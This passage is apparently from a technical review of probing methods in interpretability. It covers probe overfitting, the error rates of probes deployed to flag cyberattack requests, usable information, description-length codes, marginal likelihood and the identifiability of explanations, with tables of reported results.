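Here $k$ is the number of high-variance directions, defined as the smallest $k$ for which $\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1}$ is at least a fixed multiple of $n$. $R_k$ is an effective count of the remaining directions, and equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. Interpolation is harmless when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, $R_k$ is much larger than $n$, and the total variance divided by the largest single variance is small compared with $n$. If the last condition fails, the probe will lose the signal.

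Suppose ten directions have variance 1 and the other 4,086 have variance 0.001. With 400 prompts, the bracket is $10/400 + 400/4{,}086$, or about 0.12. The low-variance directions together act like a penalty of about 4.1 on the weights of the ten high-variance directions, which shrinks those weights by only 1%. The probe fits the noise using thousands of directions along which new activations barely vary, so the fitted noise does little harm to its predictions.

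This defence of large probes is weaker than it may appear. $R_k$ can't exceed the number of directions, so at width 4,096 interpolating several thousand noisy labels is harmful whatever the spectrum. It is also harmful with fewer prompts if the variances shrink too quickly, because $R_k$ is then small. A researcher should check a layer's spectrum before relying on the result. The theorem also covers only linear probes with squared error, and assumes that activations have independent components along their principal directions. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) weakens the assumptions about the distribution, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the analysis to other measures of the weights' size. Both still require a large effective number of low-variance directions.

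Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the wider field, that the number of dimensions is rarely the basic obstacle, because structure such as sparsity or low rank can make estimation possible. They also warn that a method can estimate well without giving valid measures of its uncertainty.

### Probes as monitors

The case for the best predictor is much simpler when a company uses a probe to flag dangerous requests. The company needs few missed attacks and few false alarms, and it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe did the computation that identified a request as dangerous.

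*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, its main language model, although the paper's error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. The preferred probe passes each token's activation through a two-layer MLP of width 100. Ten attention heads then compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and the highest-scoring window determines the result. If the model's width were 4,096, this probe would have about 420,000 parameters, or about 130 for each of the 3,175 training examples. Yet the researchers saw little or no overfitting on validation data.

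| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts (%) | False alarms, long prompts (%) | Missed short attacks (%) | Missed long attacks (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Preferred attention probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 38.14 |
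| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the preferred probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

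Parameter counts explain very little of this table. The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because averaging over as many as a million tokens diluted the signal from the few that mattered. Researchers at Anthropic instead take the maximum of a moving average, which adds no fitted parameters. This reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts to 1.73% but raised false alarms on long prompts to 13.55%. A MultiMax probe takes the single highest-scoring token for each head. Using 20 heads instead of the default ten should add only about 1,000 parameters to more than 400,000, but it raised false alarms on long prompts from under 8% to 82%, presumably because each extra head gives some harmless token another chance to score highly.

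The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes. On public datasets, the researchers' own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Their larger attention probe scored 0.975, a much smaller lead over logistic regression than over their own linear probe.

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the preferred probe's error rates on short prompts would produce about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, but AUROC doesn't depend on it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. With thresholds fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected only 64.2% and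 71.9% of cases. On another benchmark, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7–20.0%.

On another benchmark, the study had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, and concluded that this was too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 12%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 23 cases.

The amount of training data a monitor needs also depends heavily on the property it detects. When *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reduced the training data from 590 examples to 80, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies lost a few hundredths of AUROC, while probes for whether the model had followed instructions lost up to 0.21. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports useful probes trained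 on very few positive examples and many negative ones, but one of its main tests was spam detection, which is easy for current models. No single ratio of parameters to examples would fit these results.

### How hard the information is to extract

The problem remains that a sentence and its activations contain the same information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by redefining information. In its example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is useful to a reader without the key.

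Their definition therefore specifies a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader can use:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid A)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest loss that predictors in $\mathcal V$ can achieve without seeing the activation. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the reduction in loss from seeing the activation is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the reduction is proportional to $R^2$.

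The earlier example with two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, shows the difference. If the label is whether the signs agree and all four cases are equally likely, the coordinates contain 1 bit of mutual information about it. Linear probes can extract none of it, and the best they can do is predict 50% every time. After a layer computes $\max(0,a_1+a_2)$ and $\max(0,-a_1-a_2)$, a linear probe can extract the whole bit. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully notes that computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

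Restricting the predictors also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the true value and the value on $n$ training examples by

$$4\,\mathfrak R_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ if log-probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$. $\mathfrak R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the allowed predictors can match random noise on $n$ examples. A more flexible set of probes therefore needs more data for the same guarantee.

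*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition to reply to Pimentel and colleagues. It argues that if mutual information makes probing pointless, probing shouldn't aim to estimate it. It points out that a code giving each sentence its own integer would contain as much mutual information as BERT.

They also changed how researchers compare activations with a baseline $B$, such as the word's fixed vector. The usual method trains one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracts their scores. An activation that contained only the grammatical information missing from the word itself would lose this comparison, because most words are unambiguous. *Conditional probing* gives both probes the baseline and only one of them the activation:

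$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,A).$$

This quantity can't be negative as long as the probes can ignore the activation, so a negative estimate like the one for Turkish could come only from estimation error.

With linear probes on ELMo, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the information that came from context lasted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

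The definition of usable information doesn't specify which probes to allow. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to the researcher and treat it as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. The definition also ignores how many examples a probe needs to learn its task, so two representations can get the same score even if a probe needs ten examples to learn the task from one and ten thousand from the other.

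### Claims about the network

Pimentel and his co-authors had already conceded much of this in *Pareto Probing*, a second paper from 2020. They agreed that choosing probes only for performance reveals something about the sentence, not the representation. But they also found that choosing only for simplicity favours *one-hot encodings*, which give each word its own coordinate and contain no context. For simple tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity. They therefore recommended comparing representations by the best accuracy a probe can reach at each level of complexity.

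I think the argument for using the strongest probe works best for claims that information is absent. Suppose a researcher removes the directions that a linear probe used to predict part of speech, and a new linear probe then fails. An MLP may still be able to predict it, so if an MLP failed too, that would be better evidence that the information is gone. It wouldn't be proof, because even the best probe gives only a lower bound on how much information is present.

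## The view that parameters should be charged for in bits

A probe's parameters are easier to weigh against its errors when both are measured in the same unit. The *minimum description length* principle measures both in bits. Suppose a sender has activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels and no model, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits. If both sides have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $q$, that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. The total over a dataset is the probe's cross-entropy loss.

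But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender must transmit that too. A probe is worth its parameters only if it shortens the whole message, which consists of the bits for the probe plus the bits for the labels given the probe. (The same accounting applies to a sparse dictionary, with activations in place of labels.)

If a hyperplane separates the labels perfectly, for example, the sender and receiver can both list every labelling that a hyperplane could produce on these activations, and the sender transmits the position of the right one. This takes $\log_2 C(n,d)$ bits, where $C(n,d)$ is Cover's formula for the number of such labellings. For 1,000 labels, that is about 72 bits in 10 dimensions and 1,000 bits in 768. The wider probe fits perfectly but saves no bits compared with sending the labels directly, because it could have produced practically any labelling.

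### Two ways to send a probe

Sending the weights of a linear probe at width 768 directly takes 24,608 bits, at the usual 32 bits per parameter. Most of that precision is unnecessary, since small changes to a weight hardly affect the predictions. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluated probes with two codes that avoid transmitting this excess precision.

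In the *variational code*, both sides agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. The sender then chooses a distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest, and transmits weights $\theta$ drawn from it. If each of the $m$ weights is rounded to a grid with spacing $\epsilon$, this costs $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\epsilon^m)$ bits. Drawing the weights also takes random bits, and the sender can use part of some other message for these. Once the receiver has the labels, it can work out $\beta$ and recover $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\epsilon^m)$ bits of that other message. The net cost is $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$, and the grid spacing cancels. Averaging over $\beta$ and adding the cost of the labels gives

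$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid a_i)\Big].$$

Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight requires 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation of $\beta$ to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits, and a weight whose $\beta$ equals the prior requires none. A probe with many parameters can therefore need few bits if the labels constrain only a few of them.

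The *online code* never sends the weights. Both sides agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the length is

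$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here is an example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels and invented losses.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 0 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Total | | | 575 |

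The probe saves 425 of the 1,000 bits. Each probe encodes a block it wasn't trained on, so memorising earlier labels shortens the message only if it helps predict later ones. If the labels were coin tosses, the expected total would be at least 1,000 bits, however well each probe fitted its training data.

Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the message by subtracting the final probe's total loss on all the labels from the message length. If that loss were 0.3 bits per label, 300 of the 575 bits would encode the labels and 275 would encode the probe, regardless of how many weights it had. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the probe's share as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss, so a model is simple if it is learned quickly.

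Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify this estimate in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the weights that training tends to produce on these inputs. The proof needs a condition that fails if the model underfits, or if it memorises so thoroughly that its weights almost determine the training labels. Their experiments used image classifiers, not probes. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss.

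*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final model's loss on new data instead of its training loss. The two estimates differ most when a probe memorises labels assigned by coin toss. Its training loss is zero, so Voita and Titov's subtraction would attribute the whole message to the probe. Donoway and colleagues' measure would be near zero, because what the probe memorised does not help it predict new labels.

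### Code lengths for real and arbitrary labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with arbitrary tags. The training data had 950,028 words, so a uniform code for the 45 tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. The first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent. They applied Hewitt and Liang's default probe, an MLP with two hidden layers, to ELMo's context-independent word vectors and to the two layers above them.

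| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for the arbitrary tags. On the first layer, the accuracies were less than six points apart, but the arbitrary tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

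Training with the variational code also pruned the probe. For the real tags on the first layer, the pruned probe had 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, which amounts to about 40,000 of the original 2.07 million weights, or 2%. For the arbitrary tags, it had about 307,000 weights, or 15%. These counts are close to a direct measure of how many parameters a set of labels can justify, although they depend on a prior that encourages pruning.

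Code lengths also ranked layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

Voita and Titov varied the probe across ten settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight settings, but their code was longer in all ten. The online code for the real tags on the first layer stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. For the arbitrary tags on the second layer, it ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits, and the narrowest probes gave the longest codes.

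### Marginal likelihood

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a Bayesian version of the same idea. They score a probe by its *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior:

$$p(y\mid a) = \int p(y\mid a,\theta)\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The probabilities of all possible labellings must add up to 1. A probe that could easily have produced many other labellings therefore gives less probability to the one that occurred. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give a rough approximation for a single weight:

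$$p(y\mid a) \approx p(y\mid a,\hat\theta)\times\frac{\text{width of posterior}}{\text{width of prior}}.$$

The posterior is the distribution of weights that remain plausible after seeing the labels. If the labels narrow a weight's plausible range to a tenth of its original width, the evidence falls by a factor of ten, which adds 3.3 bits to the message. A weight that the labels leave unconstrained adds no bits.

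The evidence is also the product of the probe's probabilities for each label given all the earlier ones. Its code length, $-\log_2 p(y\mid a)$, therefore equals that of an online code with one label per block, where each prediction averages over all plausible weights. The variational code is longer by the divergence of $\beta$ from the posterior.

Immer and colleagues compared representations on 28 tasks, choosing the probe with the highest evidence for each. The candidates were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with varying penalties on large weights. Pure noise never beat a pretrained representation. On word-level tasks and grammatical relations, the best probe for representations other than noise was usually nonlinear. A linear probe on BERT could still overfit German parts of speech when the penalty was weak. When each weight of a linear probe for English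 parts of speech had its own penalty, the best probe set many of its weights close to zero. These results suggest that neither linearity nor the nominal parameter count is a good measure of a probe's complexity.

Less expectedly, fastText beat BERT on verb tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to the way fastText builds a word's vector from its parts, which suits a language that forms words by adding endings.

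Lotfi and colleagues argue against using marginal likelihood to choose between trained models. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, and a model with a vague prior can predict its first labels badly, learn quickly, and then predict new data better than a model with higher marginal likelihood. They find that marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with performance on new data, and propose leaving the probabilities of the first labels out of the product as a partial remedy. They also find that the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as Gaussian, is unsuitable for choosing between modern deep networks. Immer and colleagues' estimates rely on this approximation, though their probes are much smaller than those networks.

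### Accuracy at each level of complexity

A code length fixes the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its fit to the labels, because a bit used to describe the probe counts the same as a bit used to encode the labels. *Pareto Probing* compares accuracy at each level of complexity, which leaves that trade-off open. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The curve through these probes summarises a representation, and the area under it gives a single score once researchers fix a maximum complexity.

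The paper measures a probe's complexity by rank, by nuclear norm, or by memorisation, which is the probe's accuracy on its training words when their labels have been shuffled. This last measure works for any kind of probe and doesn't need a parameter count.

On part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot encodings beat BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The paper attributes this to the task, since looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels already gives 86% accuracy in English. The ranking was more plausible for dependency parsing, which covers all the grammatical dependencies in a sentence. When complexity was measured with shuffled labels, the area in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT was also ahead in three of the other four languages, but behind in Marathi, at 0.25 against 0.27.

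Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, found a kind of probe that needs fewer bits. They switched off parts of BERT itself and passed the output of the remaining subnetwork to a classifier. Each on-off mask takes one bit. BERT has 72 weight matrices of size 768 × 768, so masking whole matrices takes 72 bits, and masking individual neurons takes 55,296. For comparison, they trained an MLP probe of adjustable rank and counted each of its weights as between 1 and 32 bits. The subnetwork was more accurate at every complexity, even when each MLP weight was counted as 1 bit. For parts of speech and parsing, the subnetwork did well with only 72 bits, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

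They also compared neuron masks with a full-rank MLP on versions of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should score badly.

| Task | Trained BERT, subnetwork / MLP (%) | Random layers, trained word vectors (%) | Everything random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 / 90.3 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 / 76.7 | 54.3 / 54.1 | 39.8 / 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 / 84.8 | 68.1 / 69.4 | 30.8 / 53.3 |

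The subnetwork did better than the MLP on trained BERT in every task. The evidence that it learns less by itself is weaker. With all of BERT's weights randomized, it scored far lower than the MLP on named entities, but it scored slightly higher on parts of speech in both randomized versions of BERT.

Seventy-two bits is also too low a total, because it appears to leave out the trained classifier. With 17 part-of-speech tags, even a linear classifier has about 13,000 weights. A subnetwork that performs a task also isn't the original network. The 72 masks give $2^{72}$ possible subnetworks, and BERT normally runs with all of its matrices switched on.

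### Choices that change the length

A code length depends on decisions made before anyone sends a label, such as the choice of prior in the variational code. If a weight's $\beta$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 9.1 bits to encode under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 4.9 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 3. It takes no bits under a prior that matches $\beta$. *Pareto Probing* objects that researchers can therefore "hack" the prior to favour whichever probe they like. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes more generally that a model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

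The online code has no explicit prior, but the architecture, starting weights and training procedure act as one. The code length excludes them because the sender and receiver already share them. If the starting weights came from a probe already trained on part-of-speech tags, the code for those tags would be very short.

The message length also depends on the block sizes. If the first block in the worked example had 500 labels instead of 125, the message would take 500 + 200 = 700 bits instead of 575, with the same data and the same kind of probe. Voita and Titov used blocks that roughly double, while *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) updates the probe after every 10 examples. Lengths from different studies are comparable only if the block schedules match.

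*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the size of the dataset can reverse a ranking of representations. In its example, each input is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if a fixed, unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the input itself, and the other is a single bit that equals the label most of the time.

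Suppose the input has 768 bits and the noisy bit is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding the labels from the noisy bit takes about 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. Encoding them from the raw input takes 768 bits in total, because 768 linearly independent examples reveal the rule and later labels need no more bits. The noisy bit therefore gives the shorter code with 1,000 labels (469 bits against up to 768) but the longer one with 2,000 (938 against 768). The ranking changes at about 1,640 labels. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss and adding up only the loss above it until the probe reaches the target. If the dataset is too small for the probe to reach the target, a researcher can then see that it is too early to rank the representations.

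Counting more bits per weight also increases the amount of data a guarantee requires. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a standard bound for a finite set of possible probes. The required number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of probes, and so with the bits needed to specify one. For a logistic probe at width 4,096 with 32 bits per weight, they calculate that 40,000 examples keep accuracy within 5 points of the best possible. But they count $2^{32}\times 4{,}097$ probes, when 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each give $(2^{32})^{4{,}097}$. With that correction, the bound requires about 73 million examples. Probes need far fewer in practice, partly because the bound covers the worst case and partly because few weights need 32 bits.

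### Short codes from random networks

A network with random weights can yield a short code as well as high accuracy. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights in every layer above the word vectors. For part-of-speech tags on a larger dataset, the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for the random one, which was still only about 1/38 of the tags' length under a uniform code. The word vectors alone took 462 kilobits. The random layer presumably did better because random layers mix in information from neighbouring words.

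The code lengths separated the two networks more clearly than accuracy, which was 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one. But the separation wasn't always reliable. For coreference, where the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained second layer (55 kilobits against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

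The 102-kilobit difference in code length between the trained and random first layers is reasonable evidence that training made parts of speech easier to extract, but not that ELMo uses them to predict words, because neither code depends on ELMo's predictions.

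## The view that a good fit must also rule out rival explanations

A probe can have a short code and still be one of many explanations that fit the network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the main statistical problem in interpretability. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability has false positives of this kind too, but the paper argues that correcting for them isn't enough, because researchers often can't tell from the data which of several incompatible explanations is right.

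### An explanation as a set of answers

The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, chosen from a class $\mathcal E$, such as linear probes or circuits, to answer questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$. A question might be what the network would output if a researcher set one activation to zero. A measure $D$ scores the error in each answer. If $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from surrogate $e$, the surrogate's risk is its average error:

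$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C), S_e(q))\big].$$

The *residual risk* is the lowest risk that any surrogate in $\mathcal E$ can reach. The task is *identifiable* if only one surrogate reaches this risk, not counting differences the researcher chose in advance to ignore, such as a rotation of the activation space.

An explanation can go wrong in four ways under this definition. The researcher may have tried too few questions or inputs. The residual risk may be high, which means that even the best surrogate is poor. Several surrogates may share the lowest risk. Or the claim may go beyond the questions, as when a researcher measures how much one component affects the output and concludes that the mechanism is located there. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

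### Two pathways that each suffice

The paper gives a small example of a task that isn't identifiable. A network has one binary input $X$. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$, and either node alone would produce it.

The candidate explanations are circuits containing neither node, one of them, or both. A circuit holds the nodes it leaves out at 0, and intervening on them doesn't change its predictions. The table gives each circuit's risk if the two inputs are equally common and $D$ is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output is wrong. The last column averages over five equally likely questions about the output, one for normal operation and one each for setting $A$ to 0, $A$ to 1, $B$ to 0 and $B$ to 1.

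| Circuit | Risk, normal operation only | Risk, all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $A$ only | 0 | 0.2 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both nodes | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit normal operation perfectly, and no amount of further data from it can separate them. A Bayesian who gave the three equal prior probability would still give them equal probability after a million such runs. The paper recommends reporting the tie instead of picking one.

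Interventions distinguish the tied circuits. If a researcher sets $A$ to 0, the network still outputs $X$ through $B$, but the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. If the researcher sets $B$ to 1, the network always outputs 1, but that circuit still outputs $X$. Only the circuit with both nodes is correct on all five questions.

Dropping questions can't help here. Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of surrogates that answer every question in $\mu$ exactly. A surrogate that answers all five questions correctly also answers any four of them correctly, so if $\mu'$ contains all the questions in $\mu$ and perhaps more,

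$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu).$$

If some surrogate answers everything in $\mu'$ exactly, the members of $Z(\mu')$ are the only surrogates with the lowest risk. Removing questions from $\mu'$ keeps all of them at the lowest risk and may add others, so it can't break a tie.

This argument requires a surrogate that is exactly right on every question. Suppose the class contains only the two single-node circuits, and the questions are normal operation, setting $A$ to 1 and setting $B$ to 1. Each circuit is wrong half the time on one question, so they tie with a risk of one sixth. If the researcher drops the question about setting $A$ to 1, the circuit with only $B$ has a risk of zero and becomes the unique best explanation. The task is now identifiable, but only because the researcher dropped the one question this circuit is wrong on. A unique best explanation is therefore weak evidence if the researcher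 chose the questions after seeing the answers.

### Restricting the class or asking more questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability, which need different remedies. One is *underspecification*, where many predictors fit the same data but make different predictions on new data, as linear probes do when they have more parameters than there are prompts. The remedy is to restrict the class of predictors, which small probes, penalties on large weights and short codes all do in some way.

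*Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms that each suffice for the behaviour, like nodes $A$ and $B$. Language models also have redundant pathways. Using a smaller class of explanations doesn't help. If a researcher allowed only circuits with one node, this would exclude the correct circuit, which contains both nodes, and the circuits containing only $A$ or only $B$ would still tie. The remedy is to ask richer questions, usually by intervening on the network.

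Both remedies have drawbacks. A class that is too restricted has a high residual risk, and covering a wide range of questions takes a lot of interventional data. Interventions also stop distinguishing between explanations if the surrogate is too flexible, since some methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed even on random networks.

### Comparison with random networks

A *computational null* is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. The random BERT that predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences shows why researchers need one. Several principal components of its activations (the directions in which they vary most) also correlated with sentiment. Some of these correlations could be due to chance, as with the salmon, but the probe's held-out accuracy probably is not. Comparing the network with other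 random networks would remove that result, but correcting for multiple tests would not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and gives each a score $T$, such as a probe's held-out accuracy. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

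If the trained network were no different from a random one, its score and those of the $B$ random networks would be $B+1$ draws from the same distribution. Each would be equally likely to be the highest, so the trained network would score highest with probability $1/(B+1)$, ignoring ties. The p-value can't be smaller than that, however large the trained network's lead. It is at least 0.048 with 20 random networks and at least 0.0099 with 100. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 5% threshold by 12 would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

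The paper ran this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, it trained linear probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it, so this result isn't evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

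On part-of-speech tags with 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after random processing.

The last task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was highly significant by the end of the network. Someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would credit the whole score to the network's layers, even though most of it came from the word vectors.

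These results depend on the choice of null. Randomising the whole network tests what all of training added, while keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest tests what the later layers added. Shuffling the labels only tests whether they are related to the activations. The paper calls the random-network test a very low bar because it rules out only one kind of rival. All three tied circuits in the two-pathway example, for instance, could easily beat a random network.

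### Exhaustive searches of small networks

Researchers can count rival explanations directly only in a network small enough to check every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks trained on simple logic tasks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

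The first of their two searches started from circuits. They ran each subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and listed the ways of reading each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could implement it. They tested candidates with an *interchange intervention*, which copies the activations of some neurons from a run on one input and pastes them into a run on another. If those neurons implement a step of the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if the result of that step were swapped in the same way. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both. Even after they kept only minimal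 matches, excluding any that another match subsumes, 159 remained.

Counting the circuit explanations exaggerates how much some of them differ. Another XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. In one of those circuits, one neuron computes NAND of the inputs (0 only when both are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only when both are 0). Both feed into a third neuron, which could be computing OR of their values or copying the NAND value. These two readings differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. An intervention that forced those values might distinguish them. But the 159 matches had already passed every interchange intervention, so more interventions of that type wouldn't reduce their number.

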